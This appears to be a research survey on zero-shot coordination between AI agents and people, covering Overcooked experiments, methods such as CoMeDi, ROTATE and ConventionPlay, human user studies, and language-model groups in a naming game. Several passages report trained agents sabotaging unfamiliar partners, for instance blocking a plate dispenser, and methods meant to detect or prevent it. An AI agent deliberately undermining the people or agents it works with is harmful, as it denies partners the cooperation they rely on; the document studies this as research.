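In cross-play, agents from the first two methods blocked the plate dispenser so that their partner couldn't finish a dish. The last method found no meaningful difference between policies, which is more useful than finding a false one if the kitchen has only one convention.

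However, another experiment in the paper shows that rival habits can exist even in Cramped Room, at least for an agent too rigid to step aside. The researchers took a trained self-play agent that scored 240 with itself and used manipulators to search for a sensible partner that it could not work with. It scored 4.6 with the partner they found. The self-play agent relied on both cooks moving around each other clockwise, but the new partner moved anticlockwise.

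Rational policy gradient is also slow. Rewarding low cross-play in a population of two takes about twice as long as ordinary training, and adding the manipulators about triples that time. The method needs large batches of games because its estimates of the manipulators' influence are noisy. It also doesn't guarantee that the base agents will end up satisfying the rule.

### What each remedy takes for granted

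ADVERSITY has the strictest requirements for the game. Players must take turns and see each other's actions, some information must be hidden, and the program must be able to continue the game from imagined cards. Mixed-play requires only that one policy can take over from another in the middle of a game.

But mixed-play assumes that each handshake reduces the reward. Suppose the cooks could also flash a light at every step without losing any reward. They could then repeat the handshake throughout the game and know at once when their real partner had returned, so they could again sabotage strangers without hurting their play with each other. Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest that designers remove such signals or attach a penalty to them.

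The rule behind rational policy gradient doesn't depend on hidden information or on how much reward agents lose by signalling. Its weakness is that it judges a policy by how well it does from the start of the game with one suitable partner. In the earlier example of the cook and the plate, if some partner always picks up the plate, the cook never gets a chance to sabotage that game. The cook can then be a best response to that partner, so the rule would accept it. Training base agents with each other probably makes this less likely in practice, but the rule doesn't exclude it.

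*ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) makes the general version of this point. It proposes requiring instead that, from every position the agents actually reach, some partner can still get a good return with the policy. Neither requirement implies the other, because the cook with the plate can pass the first and fail the second, while a competent but slightly wasteful cook can fail the first and pass the second.

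They also argue that whether a behaviour is sabotage depends on the training objective. Their example is a robot chef in a narrow corridor that stops for the rest of the game if anyone comes too close. The robot may have learned this because its designers rewarded safety, or because its training rewarded low scores with strangers. An observer could not tell which from the behaviour alone. This is a problem for tests that count suspicious actions, although playing an unplayable card in Hanabi is hard to explain as caution.

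ROTATE trains one adaptable agent and keeps adding teammates that the agent handles badly. Each new teammate is trained to maximise the gap between the best return any partner could get with it and the return the agent gets now. It is also rewarded for the best possible return itself, measured from positions in both self-play and cross-play. A teammate that makes a position hopeless for every partner therefore loses both this reward and the gap it is trained to maximise.

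Wang and colleagues tried this on a matching game with five rounds and a third action, "sabotage", which subtracts 1 point and ends the game. A player might have to choose an action in any of 341 situations. When the researchers measured the gap only from the start of the game, teammates were almost certain to choose sabotage in more than a third of these situations. With the full objective, the probability of sabotage was close to zero in all of them.

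CoMeDi looks better in Wang and colleagues' larger tests than in the Cramped Room results. Across a food-gathering game and the five standard kitchens, ROTATE had the highest average score with unfamiliar teammates in five of the six tasks, and CoMeDi was the best of the older methods. Wang and colleagues attribute CoMeDi's performance to mixed-play, which resembles their own use of positions from cross-play. Mixed-play may therefore leave some sabotage in a population and still produce useful training partners.

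The most helpful teammates were not always the best training partners. In Counter Circuit, raising the bonus for competence made the teammates easier to work with, but the agent did best with new partners when the bonus was moderate. In the food-gathering game, a larger bonus helped throughout.

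## Kitchens with human players: more partners or more kitchens

How much a varied partner population helps an agent work with people depends partly on which conventions people use. Sarkar and colleagues examined this in a user study of CoMeDi, their method for training incompatible policies, which uses mixed-play to guard against sabotage.

### Which conventions do people follow?

Sarkar and colleagues trained eight policies with CoMeDi. They trained a single agent both to score well with a copy of itself and to imitate what each of the eight did in its own games. They built a second agent the same way from policies trained without mixed-play, and a third from policies trained with ADAP's measure of behavioural diversity. They trained a fourth by ordinary self-play.

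Twenty-five people played two 40-second games with each agent, in random order, first in Cramped Room and then in Coordination Ring. The table gives the average number of dishes delivered with people and, for comparison, with a copy of the same agent:

| Agent | Coordination Ring: with people | Coordination Ring: with itself | Cramped Room: with people | Cramped Room: with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
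| CoMeDi | 3.68 | 5.36 | 4.72 | 5.52 |
| CoMeDi without mixed-play | 2.48 | 3.06 | 4.28 | 4.68 |
| ADAP | 2.24 | 1.90 | 3.36 | 2.75 |
| Self-play | 2.08 | 3.47 | 3.68 | 4.36 |

In Coordination Ring, people averaged 3.25 dishes with an expert human partner who had practised adapting to different styles. Only the CoMeDi agent scored higher (p = 0.045). The comparison is rough because the expert played in person with eight other people, who had already practised with all four agents.

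To see which conventions people followed, the researchers trained a classifier to identify which of the eight CoMeDi policies a situation was most typical of. They applied it to 5,000 situations from games between people and the CoMeDi agent in Coordination Ring. The classifier gave one policy a probability above 50% in 2,349 of them. Half of these matched the first policy, which came from ordinary self-play. A quarter matched the third policy and 15% matched the eighth.

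Of the 25 people, 20 matched the self-play policy most often, three matched the eighth and two matched the third. Nobody followed one policy throughout. One person, for example, matched the eighth policy in 65% of the clear cases and the self-play policy in 27%. The third policy's share is large given that only two people mainly followed it, so others probably followed it occasionally.

These figures reflect the agent's behavior as well as the people's. The agent chose half of the actions, and a person who gives way to it will end up in situations typical of its conventions.

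### More conventions or more situations?

How closely people matched the self-play convention was a poor guide to how well they did with the self-play agent. That agent scored worst in Coordination Ring, though it should suit people well if most of them follow its convention. In Cramped Room, only 5% of the clear matches were with the self-play policy, and it was nobody's most common match, but the self-play agent still beat the ADAP agent and came within about one dish of CoMeDi.

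It more likely scored poorly because it could not handle small departures from its routine. Participants complained that it froze, stood in the way holding an onion, or waited in front of a pot without pressing the button. This fits the finding from OvercookedV2 that unfamiliar situations cause much of the trouble in these kitchens.

The agent trained without mixed-play also had eight policies to learn from, but it delivered 1.2 fewer dishes than CoMeDi in Coordination Ring, which supports the same conclusion. Mixed-play discourages sabotage and also gives policies practice in unfamiliar situations.

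The CoMeDi agent is also more skilled at the game. In Coordination Ring, it delivers 1.89 more dishes than the self-play agent when each is paired with a copy of itself, and its lead is smaller with people, at 1.60. Sarkar and colleagues credit both the variety of conventions and the agent's robustness, but the study can't separate their effects from that of skill. Doing so would require comparing agents that play equally well with copies of themselves and were trained on equally many situations, but learned different numbers of conventions.

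Knowing several conventions is also not enough if the agent keeps switching between them. The CoMeDi agent has no memory, so it cannot use what has worked so far to decide whether to stick to a routine. One participant noticed that it sometimes broke the flow after a while.

Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, give the agent a memory and a small set of skills, usually six. One part of the agent picks a skill z and keeps it until it decides to switch, while another part chooses the individual actions. To stop the skills from becoming identical, the second part earns a bonus equal to

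KL(π(a | s, z) ‖ π(a | s)),

which measures how much its actions under skill z differ from its average behaviour in the same situation. In a test with 24 people, this agent scored higher than an older agent with switchable skills in all five standard kitchens, for example 60 points to 46 in Coordination Ring. The participants did not play with any other kind of agent, so the test doesn't show whether switchable skills work better than a more varied population.

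### Partners with preferences of their own

People also differ in what they want, like the person in the earlier example who preferred tomato soup to the higher-scoring onion soup. The two cooks then have different goals, so that person is not following a rival convention in Lewis's sense.

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* prepares agents for this with a method called Hidden-Utility Self-Play. It trains pairs in which one player maximises the real reward and the other maximises a hidden reward of the form

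R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … ,

where each φ records whether a certain event has happened, such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup, and each w is a random weight. A large positive weight on tomatoes and a negative one on onions, for example, would produce a cook who cares only about tomato soup.

The researchers keep the players with hidden rewards, except those that cause nearly the same events as others. The remaining players make up half of the final population of 36, and the other half comes from maximum-entropy training on the real reward. The agent then learns to earn the highest real reward with partners drawn from this population.

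The paper proves that for any fixed way of playing, some hidden reward makes it part of an equilibrium. This is weaker than it sounds, because a hidden reward that is always zero makes every policy a best response. In practice, the method depends on a designer writing a list of events that captures what people care about.

The new agent scored 278 points with a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in pots, while the three alternatives, including Fictitious Co-Play, each scored at most 23. Its advantage was much smaller in onion-only kitchens with partner networks that imitate people, where it usually scored about the same as the best alternative.

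The study also included 60 volunteers, divided among five kitchens. They first played freely and ranked the agents by helpfulness, then tried to score as many points as possible. The free play matters because people trying to score points may adapt to the agent. Volunteers preferred the new agent during free play.

In the second stage, the agents scored about the same in Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, but the new agent did better in Counter Circuit, where it passed more onions over the counter. In the kitchen with distant tomatoes, it correctly added tomatoes to a partly filled tomato pot 1.41 times per game on average, which the other agents never did. This flexibility hardly lowered scores when people preferred onions, since teams with the new agent then scored 340 points, compared with 344 for teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent.

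### Generating a new partner for every game

Instead of listing preferences, a designer can learn the variety from recorded games. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, do this with two networks that train together. The encoder reads the record of a game and summarises how a player behaved in 16 numbers, called z. The decoder uses z and the game so far to predict the player's next action. Training maximises

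average log-probability of the recorded actions − β × KL(q(z | game) ‖ N(0, I)),

where q is the encoder's distribution over z. The second term keeps the summaries close to a standard normal distribution, N(0, I). The program can then draw a new z from that distribution and use the decoder as a new player. A z that lies between a cook who fetches onions and one who serves soup might produce a cook who does some of both.

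The agent trains with a newly drawn partner in every game. The recordings can come from a simulated population, from people, or from both. With both, the networks first learn from simulated partners and then adjust to a small number of human games. The program draws z near the average of the human games, so that most partners resemble people.

Liang and colleagues tested nine agents with 80 people in one-minute games, using Counter Circuit and a similar kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, where a wrong ingredient can spoil the soup. In the table, "direct" agents trained with the original partners and "generated" agents trained with partners drawn from the model. For human games, the direct partner is a network that imitates people.

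| Source of partners | Counter Circuit: direct | Counter Circuit: generated | Onion and tomato kitchen: direct | Onion and tomato kitchen: generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 26 | 58 | 34 | 65 |
| CoMeDi | 57 | 72 | 27 | 35 |
| Maximum entropy | 76 | 81 | 64 | 88 |
| Human games | 54 | 60 | 85 | 78 |
| Maximum entropy and human games | – | 91 | – | 93 |

Generated partners improved the average score in seven of the eight direct comparisons, although the gain for maximum entropy in Counter Circuit could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). The improvement for Fictitious Co-Play was very large, but its population came from only eight training runs, a quarter as many as Strouse and colleagues used.

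Human data was more useful here than in Strouse and colleagues' study. In the kitchen with tomatoes, the agent trained with a simple imitation of people outscored every agent trained directly with a simulated population. The combined version scored higher than that agent, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.43).

CoMeDi showed a weakness in the same kitchen. If one cook starts an onion soup and the other adds tomatoes, the team can reach a position it cannot recover from. Mixed-play, the safeguard against sabotage, would require both players to continue well from such positions. CoMeDi therefore avoided having onion and tomato strategies in the same population, and its policies never learned to use tomatoes. A generative model trained on that population could not supply a tomato strategy either.

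People also changed, scoring higher as they played more games, and about half had described themselves as Overcooked novices. The random order of agents keeps this improvement from favouring any one of them, but a score still partly measures how quickly a person can learn to work with an agent.

### One partner, very many kitchens

All these methods vary the partner and keep the kitchen fixed. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, do the opposite. Their agent trains only with itself, but in a new kitchen each time:

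1. The program takes the walls of one of the five standard kitchens and removes everything else.
2. It places onions, plates, pots and delivery counters at random, with at least one of each where a cook can reach it.
3. It places the two cooks at random and sometimes rotates the kitchen by 90 degrees.
4. Both cooks follow the policy in training, as in ordinary self-play.

The generator can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ kitchens. Training lasted three billion steps and left out the five standard kitchens, which the researchers used for testing. The test kitchens were still partly familiar, because their walls appeared in training. The program rejected a generated kitchen only if all its equipment was in the same places as in a standard one.

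In a smaller game, a grid version of the XOR game, two agents start on opposite sides and earn a reward by going to different goal squares, so one might go up while the other goes down. Self-play agents from separate runs often choose incompatible goals. An agent trained with Fictitious Co-Play learned to respond to its partner's choice but failed when the goals moved. An agent trained on random positions scored 0.93 with unfamiliar partners in an arrangement it had never seen, where a perfect response to either solution would score about 0.96.

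When a second pair of goals raised the number of solutions from two to four, this agent's score with unfamiliar partners fell to 0.40. That was still better than Fictitious Co-Play (0.25) and ordinary self-play (0.08), but variety in the task did not remove the coordination problem.

In the five standard kitchens, agents from separate runs of Cross-Environment Cooperation scored higher when paired with each other than agents from the methods that had trained in those kitchens. In 100 other new kitchens, agents trained in a single kitchen with Fictitious Co-Play scored zero. So did agents trained with E3T, a form of self-play that adds randomness to the partner's actions and trains the agent to predict them.

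Agents from separate runs could score well together just because every run had learned the same convention, such as walking clockwise. Jha and colleagues therefore also paired their agents with agents from other algorithms, and found that their agents did about as well as the population-based agents in the standard kitchens.

They then tested the agents with 80 people, 40 in Coordination Ring and 40 in Counter Circuit. The agent trained on many kitchens scored significantly higher than Fictitious Co-Play but lower than E3T, which had trained in the test kitchens. But people rated it more adaptive, more consistent and less frustrating than E3T, and it collided with them least often. The researchers suggest that an agent that adapts readily may score lower because it goes along with a person's inefficient plan.

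### Why varied kitchens might discourage arbitrary conventions

A self-play agent trained in one kitchen can memorise a route, such as walking to the third square from the left and picking up whatever is there, but this is useless when the onions move. An agent that has to work in many kitchens does better with rules about objects, such as taking an onion to a pot that needs one. These rules are also less likely to fail because of an unfamiliar partner's actions.

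Jha and colleagues found some evidence for this in Counter Circuit. One self-play agent had learned to go clockwise and another anticlockwise, and they struggled to work together. Each followed a fixed route and seemed to visit at most one of the two pots. An agent trained on many kitchens moved around more evenly, spent most of its time near the equipment and could work with both self-play agents.

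Varied kitchens also put the cooks in many more positions, so part of the benefit may be the same as that of state augmentation.

Some arbitrary conventions, such as "go clockwise around the counter", should survive this training because they work in every kitchen. The clockwise rule can still work after the pots are moved, and rotating a kitchen by 90 degrees doesn't change which direction is clockwise. Mirroring the kitchens would not remove the convention either if both cooks saw the same mirrored kitchen, since they could still agree to go clockwise. Other-Play avoids this by giving the two players different relabellings.

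### Varying both

Jha and colleagues also tried adding partner variety by combining their method with E3T, which made half of the partner's behaviour random. In the standard kitchens, the average score for agents paired across separate training runs fell from 131 to 28. They suspected that combining random partners with changing kitchens made learning too noisy, and that the agent needed a larger network and more training.

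Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, made the combination of varied partners and varied kitchens work with their method, Cross-Environment Co-Play. They first train six self-play agents separately, each on many generated kitchens. As in Fictitious Co-Play, they keep an early, a middle and a late version of each agent, which gives 18 partners. A new agent then trains with these frozen partners, again in changing kitchens.

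The new agent must also predict the next state of the game from what it has seen and its own action, which requires it to anticipate what its partner will do. Agents without this task scored clearly lower in cross-play, so the variety of partners and kitchens does not account for all of the improvement.

To test whether varied tasks alone prevent conventions, the researchers used a game in which two agents must both go to the same goal, out of two. Agents trained by self-play on many goal positions still did well with their own partners when the goals moved to new places. With unfamiliar partners, they scored about half as much as the new method's agents. This is roughly what we would expect if each training run had its own way of choosing between the goals and unfamiliar partners matched by chance.

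The training partners in the kitchens also followed competing conventions. When holding an onion in the bottom left corner of Coordination Ring, some partners preferred to go up, starting a clockwise loop, and others preferred to go right, starting an anticlockwise one. In one position in Counter Circuit, some partners preferred to walk left and others to use the pot above them.

Zhang and colleagues measured diversity by comparing the partners' action probabilities in the same situations. Averaged over the five standard kitchens, their population scored 0.30, close to Fictitious Co-Play's 0.31 and below CoMeDi's 0.43. Training on many kitchens therefore produced about as much variety in behaviour as training separate agents in one kitchen. In Coordination Ring, though, it produced less, scoring 0.25 compared with 0.38 for Fictitious Co-Play. Like other measures of behaviour, this one doesn't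 show how badly the partners would do together.

Seventy-three people each played one game with each of six agents, in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. The new agent scored significantly higher than Fictitious Co-Play, maximum-entropy training, CoMeDi, Cross-Environment Cooperation and PACE, a method that rewards an agent for identifying its partner. The new agent and Cross-Environment Cooperation had never trained in either kitchen, but the other four had. People also found the new agent more adaptive and less frustrating, and said it got in their way less.

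This is good evidence that partner variety helps beyond kitchen variety, although the prediction task may account for part of the lead over Cross-Environment Cooperation. The test also left out the generative partner models and E3T, which had outscored Cross-Environment Cooperation when playing with people in 2025.

The new agent adapts at least to its partner's skill. In one situation in Coordination Ring, it holds an onion while the top pot needs one more and the right pot needs two. With a well-trained partner, it tends to use the right pot, which is closer, and leave the partner to finish filling it. With a partner from early in training, it tends to walk to the top pot so that at least one soup starts cooking. The network's internal state also roughly tracked how experienced human participants said they were. However, Zhang and colleagues found that this state captured a partner's general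 skill rather than their specific intentions, so it is less clear whether the agent detects which way around the ring a person wants to go.

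## ConventionPlay: when to follow a partner and when to lead

An agent that has learned to go both ways around the ring still has to find out which way its partner is going. Most methods try to recognise the partner's convention and then follow it. But some partners could also follow a better convention than the one they start with, and the agent can do better by leading them to it.

### Watching a group before joining it

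The task is easiest if the agent can observe a group in advance. Lerer and Peysakhovich propose observationally augmented self-play, in which the agent trains in simulation with the help of a few recorded actions from the group. Each simulated player i maximises

expected return + λ Σ log πᵢ(a | s),

where the sum runs over the recorded situations s and the actions a that the corresponding member of the group took in them.

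The recordings only have to steer training towards the right equilibrium. In the two-player matching game, gradient ascent leads to "both A" if p + q starts above 1. A team that starts at p = 0.3 and q = 0.4 ends at "both B". If a recording shows player 1 picking A, the designer can start p at 1 instead, which raises the sum to 1.4. Lerer and Peysakhovich prove a similar result for games where a convention becomes more attractive to follow the more closely the partner follows it. In these games, starting from the recorded actions never makes the group's convention harder to reach, and some recordings make it reachable from more starting points.

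But forcing a player to repeat the recorded action throughout training can backfire. Suppose five agents choose A or B, and each earns a point for every other agent that matches it. If one agent must always play A, the other four can settle on B, a split that would not be stable if the fifth were free to switch.

In the traffic game, 20 recorded actions, two for each driver, were enough for a new driver to learn which side of the road to use. Imitating those 20 actions without self-play did not produce a competent driver. The method also helped in a simulated stag hunt, where agents trained by self-play alone never learned to hunt the stag. An agent that also trained on a moderate number of recordings from a pair of hunters often learned to do so, and it then scored higher than a pair of agents trained together by self-play.

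The method needs recordings of each group and a new round of training for each one. It also assumes the group already follows a stable convention.

### Reusing what does not depend on the partner

Much of what an agent learns about a task applies to every partner. Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, therefore divide the agent's network into a shared task module g and a separate module gᵢ for each partner i. The probability of action a in situation s is proportional to

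g(a | s) × gᵢ(a | z),

where z is the task module's summary of the situation. Training pushes g towards the average of the agent's policies with all its partners.

Suppose two players earn a point when they pull the same lever, but only some levers give points. If only lever 1 does, the agent pulls it with every partner, so the task module puts all its weight on lever 1 and the agent has no trouble with a new partner. If levers 2 and 4 both give points and half the partners prefer each, the module gives each a weight of ½. With a new partner, the agent only has to learn which of the two to pull.

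Shih and colleagues also had 23 pairs of people play a game like this. The pairs made five attempts at each of three situations, then moved on to new ones. On their first attempt at a new situation, they coordinated much better if the two good levers were the same as in an earlier situation, so they seem to have carried their convention over. In simulations, agents with the divided network generally adapted to new partners faster than the alternatives. But the method requires knowing which partner the agent is playing with, and the agent needs further training to adapt to a new one.

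*CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the further training. Its Coordination Transformer uses the same type of network as language models. The researchers gave simulated partners different hidden rewards, as in Hidden-Utility Self-Play, and trained a best response to each. They then trained the transformer on 36 of these best responses to predict the right action, given the current situation and the records of five games with the same partner. With a new partner, the transformer starts with no records and adds one after each game, while its weights stay the same.

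Across five Overcooked kitchens, CooT averaged 69 points with unfamiliar partners, compared with 56 for the best alternatives. Most of its improvement came in the first 15 games. When the researchers replaced its partner with one that had different preferences, it recovered within six games. It performed worse when it kept more than five games on record, possibly because the older games were out of date.

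In a study with 36 people in the Coordination Ring kitchen, teams averaged 63.5 points with CooT and 53.0 with the next best agent, and half the participants chose CooT as their best partner. But with simulated partners in the same kitchen, CooT did no better than Hidden-Utility Self-Play.

### Why followers get stuck

CooT learned from partners whose preferences never changed, and the usual generalist agent also trains with partners that each follow a fixed convention. Following such partners is the right choice. Suppose a match on A pays 5 points, a match on B pays 3, and a mismatch pays nothing. If the partner always plays B, an agent that tries A earns nothing instead of 3 points, so the agent learns not to try A. It will then also settle for B with a partner who starts with B but could switch to A.

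Two followers can do even worse, because each may wait for the other to choose. *NestRL* tested this in a kitchen with three recipes, where both cooks had to contribute an ingredient to the same dish. Agents from five existing methods succeeded in about 95% of games with fixed partners, but in only 35% to 56% with partners that had themselves learned to follow. The agents committed to a recipe before their partner in fewer than half the games, and the teams often deadlocked.

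*NestRL* cites a 2022 proof by Loftin and Oliehoek that no algorithm can guarantee cooperation with all possible adaptive partners in repeated coordination games. They suggest a hierarchy instead, in which agents at each level learn to work with the agents below them. ConventionPlay, which Loftin helped develop, uses such a hierarchy.

### When probing pays for itself

To find out whether a partner can switch, an agent has to try the better convention for a while and accept some mismatches. In the game above, with 20 rounds and a partner who starts with B, an agent that follows immediately earns 20 × 3 = 60 points.

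Suppose it instead plays A for three rounds, which earn nothing. If the partner then switches to A, the remaining 17 rounds earn 17 × 5 = 85 points. If the partner stays with B, the agent switches to B and earns 17 × 3 = 51. Compared with playing B from the start, probing gains 25 points with a flexible partner and loses 9 with a fixed one, so it earns more on average if the chance that the partner can switch is above 9/34, or about 26%.

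In general, let the game last T rounds, let the better convention pay H per round and the partner's current one L, and let probing take m rounds. Probing pays if the probability q of a switch satisfies

q > mL / ((H − L)(T − m)).

With these payoffs, a one-round probe is worthwhile if q is above 8%, a five-round probe is worthwhile if q is above 50%, and an eight-round probe is never worthwhile. In a 100-round game, the threshold for a three-round probe is below 5%. If both conventions have the same payoff, there is no reason to probe.

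The agent may also have to decide whether to try another convention after one fails. Suppose the three-round attempt at A has just failed, and a third convention, C, is worth 4 points. With 17 rounds left, trying C for three rounds raises the expected score only if the partner is more than 64% likely to know it. An agent therefore needs to learn which conventions are worth trying, in what order and for how long.

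### Partners that know some of the conventions

ConventionPlay trains an agent to make these decisions in four steps:

1. Train 30 or 40 policies by self-play with different random seeds. Each normally follows one fixed convention.
2. Play every pairing and divide the policies into conventions by grouping similar rows of the cross-play matrix.
3. Choose random sets of conventions, each with at least two conventions but never all of them. For each set, train a follower as a best response to policies from those conventions only.
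4. Train the final agent with both the fixed policies and the followers. It has a memory, so it can learn about its partner during the game.

The invented driving matrix from the start of the report shows how the grouping works. After dividing the scores by 100, the squared distance between A's and B's rows is 0.0038, and between A's and C's it is 2.89. Sriraman and colleagues convert a squared distance d² into a similarity of e^(−d²), which gives 0.996 for A and B and 0.056 for A and C. The spectral clustering algorithm then groups policies with high similarities.

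Their other grouping method gives each policy a weight for how strongly it belongs to each convention, and fits these weights to reproduce the matrix as closely as possible. It assumes that any two policies with the same convention work well together, which can fail if the convention requires the players to take different roles.

Grouping is useful even without the followers, because self-play may find some conventions much more often than others. Sriraman and colleagues tested this in a game where one convention covered six actions and two others covered one each. Drawing training partners equally from each convention raised the generalist agent's score by up to 40% when test partners were spread evenly across the conventions.

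Because not every follower knows every convention, the final agent has to learn in the last step to find the best convention that its particular partner can manage. If every follower knew them all, the agent could stick to the best one whenever its partner seemed flexible. It gets no extra reward for influencing its partner, so it learns to lead only where leading raises the team's return.

### Results in three games

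Sriraman and colleagues tested ConventionPlay in three games:

- **Repeated matrix game:** the players try to match on one of eight actions for 20 rounds, and each sees the partner's last three actions.
- **Point Mass Rendezvous:** the players try to meet at one of six landmarks.
- **Task-Relay:** the players build one object together in one of five ways, such as welding or riveting. Only one player can hold the object at a time, and changing tools takes time, so one should prepare the next tool while the other works.

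Each game had a version in which all conventions were worth the same, one in which some were better than others, and one in which every convention had a different value. The table gives results for the last version, as a percentage of each game's highest possible score. The ConventionPlay results are for the variant that uses spectral clustering, and "best other" is the highest score any other method achieved with that kind of partner.

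| Game | Fixed partners: ConventionPlay | Fixed partners: best other | Trained followers: ConventionPlay | Trained followers: best other | Hand-coded followers: ConventionPlay | Hand-coded followers: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix game | 36.6 | 37.4 | 52.6 | 48.1 | 17.2 | 15.9 |
| Rendezvous | 60.6 | 56.5 | 66.1 | 53.7 | 36.6 | 27.9 |
| Task-Relay | 44.7 | 44.3 | 53.7 | 14.5 | 58.6 | 24.8 |

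Many scores are low because a partner that knows only poor conventions cannot earn much with anyone.

Sriraman and colleagues report that, when conventions differ in value, ConventionPlay loses 0 to 5% with fixed partners and gains 10 to 50% with adaptive ones. These ranges are approximate. With fixed partners in the version of Task-Relay where some conventions were better than others, ConventionPlay scored 74, about 9% below the best alternative's 81.

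The size of the loss also depends on how we measure it. In the matrix game, it is less than one point in the table. But as a share of the best possible score with each partner, ConventionPlay reaches 86% and Fictitious Co-Play, which trains with early and late versions of self-play agents, reaches 95%. The two measures differ because ConventionPlay wastes the most rounds on probing when its partner is fixed on a poor convention, and those rounds are worth little on the game's overall scale.

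The agents' behaviour fits the explanation. When a partner in the matrix game always played the least valuable action, most other methods matched that action within one to three rounds, while ConventionPlay tried other actions for three to six rounds. In another test, partners could adapt for a limited number of rounds before settling on one action, and ConventionPlay's advantage grew as that number increased.

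Much of the large gap in Task-Relay comes from deadlock, where followers repeated actions that did not commit them to any way of building the object. Training with adaptive partners does not always prevent deadlock. SyKLRBR, an earlier method, also trains with followers, but its followers have learned from the whole population. It scored 44 with fixed partners and only 3 with trained followers.

With fixed partners, plain Fictitious Co-Play scored higher than LIPO, CoMeDi and maximum-entropy populations in seven of the nine versions of the games. This casts some doubt on the idea that deliberately varied populations make better training partners, but the populations differed in size. Fictitious Co-Play trained with 30 or 40 self-play policies, while the other three methods had 20 in the matrix game, 12 in the rendezvous game and at most 10 in Task-Relay. With trained followers in the version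 of the matrix game shown above, maximum-entropy training and the original CoMeDi scored about twice as much as Fictitious Co-Play.

ConventionPlay's results come from games with only five to eight conventions, and the researchers gave the grouping algorithm the number of conventions. The researchers also knew the conventions when they built the test partners. They produced the trained followers for testing with the same procedure as those used in training, although with different underlying policies, so the hand-coded followers are a somewhat harder test. Results also varied between training runs and grouping methods. In the version of Task-Relay in the table, the matrix-based grouping scored only 32 with trained followers, and the standard deviation was 21 points.

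Leading may also reduce performance when both players do it. In the earlier workshop version, Sriraman and colleagues paired agents with copies of themselves in a matrix game with unequal payoffs. ConventionPlay reached 60% of the achievable score, compared with 71% to 92% for the other methods, though it did best in the equivalent rendezvous game. The workshop version chose the followers' training partners differently, so the newer agents may not behave the same way.

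### Leading people

Sriraman and colleagues have not tested ConventionPlay with people, but the similar method in *NestRL* has had a small test with people. That method trains followers with fixed, hand-designed partners, then trains another agent with those followers. The followers learned to wait, committing to a recipe after their partner in 86% of games. The agent trained with them learned to commit first, which it did in 80% of games.

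When the followers could make only some of the recipes, the agent instead learned to pick up one ingredient and watch how its partner reacted. If the partner could not use that ingredient, the agent switched to a suitable one in 61% of games. Even then, it succeeded only 21% of the time.

Twenty-five people each played ten games with this agent and ten with PACE, which rewards an agent for identifying its partner. Teams delivered a dish in 80% of games with the new agent and 52% with PACE. The new agent also improved over each set of five games, while PACE did not. PACE had trained only with fixed partners and used a different network, so training with followers may not explain the whole difference. But in simulation, training PACE with followers raised its success with unfamiliar adaptive partners from 56% to 83%, which suggests that this training matters a lot.

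### Agreeing through attention

An agent that probes its partner learns the partner's abilities from mismatches, which reduce reward. MATE, the attention-sharing method of Benintendi and colleagues, instead lets agents agree during play by following each other's attention.

The training target for each agent's attention gives more weight to objects that its partner will attend to sooner. An object the partner attends to now gets a weight of 1, and one it will attend to δ steps later gets η^δ. With η = 0.9, if the partner attends to a green card now and a blue card two steps later, the cards get weights of 1 and 0.81, or 55% and 45% after rescaling.

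In the game where two players must choose the same one of five cards, separately trained MATE agents matched 82% of the time, while Other-Play agents matched 20% of the time, the rate expected by chance. Every part of MATE was necessary. Without Other-Play's random relabellings in training, agents matched perfectly with the partners they had trained with but only at the chance rate with others. Removing either the view of the partner's attention or the training to attend to the same objects left agents no better than chance, even with the partners they had trained with.

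MATE also helped two agents choose among eight apples that they could only collect together. MATE agents trained separately scored 0.45 when paired, almost the same as with their own partners (0.46), while ordinary self-play agents scored 0.23 in cross-play. The benefit was less clear in the simple Demo Cook kitchen from OvercookedV2, where MATE scored 132 in cross-play and training with a large bonus for unpredictable actions scored 125, with a standard error of 14. The cooks' fields of view overlapped for only about two thirds of the game, which limited how often shared attention could help.

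Unlike ConventionPlay, MATE does not need a list of conventions or a population of partners, and its agents can agree on a card before either commits to it. But MATE works only with partners that share their attention, whereas a ConventionPlay agent only needs to observe its partner's actions. Training MATE also requires a program that can identify the relevant objects. The card game does not test whether MATE agents would lead each other to a better option, because all five cards are worth the same. Benintendi and colleagues have not tested whether the attention signal would be useful to a human partner.

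## Groups of language models agreeing on a name

In the naming game, a group has to settle on one name for something, although its members meet only in pairs. When two players meet, each proposes a name without talking to the other first. They gain points if the names match and lose points if they differ. Each player remembers only its own recent meetings and never sees what the whole group is doing. In laboratory experiments, people playing the game do reach agreement.

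Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had language models play the naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, which *Science Advances* published in 2025. They used three models from Meta's Llama family and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now several generations old. Each group consisted of copies of one model. The standard group had 24 agents, ten letters to choose from and a memory of five meetings. Both players gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. The program shuffled the list of letters for each agent at every meeting, so agents could not coordinate by picking the first one. The prompt described a game between two players and did not mention a group.

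Unlike most agents in the earlier cases, these agents learn without any change to their networks' weights. Before each choice, an agent receives a written record of its last five meetings, and only this record changes. The group's convention therefore exists only in its members' records, and erasing them would return the group to its initial state. The agents also choose from the same names and have learned from much the same text, so some names can act as focal points before the first meeting.

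Groups reached agreement with each of the four models. Several letters were about equally popular at first, then one quickly took over. All but the Llama 2 groups had settled by about round 15. Each agent has at least one meeting per round on average. Llama 3 groups of up to 200 agents also agreed, in a similar number of rounds, and so did groups choosing among all 26 letters.

### Do separate groups choose the same name?

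When separate groups of the same model had ten letters to choose from, they settled on different letters, but chose some much more often than others. When Llama 3 groups could choose from the whole alphabet, they consistently chose A, which their members already preferred before they first interacted.

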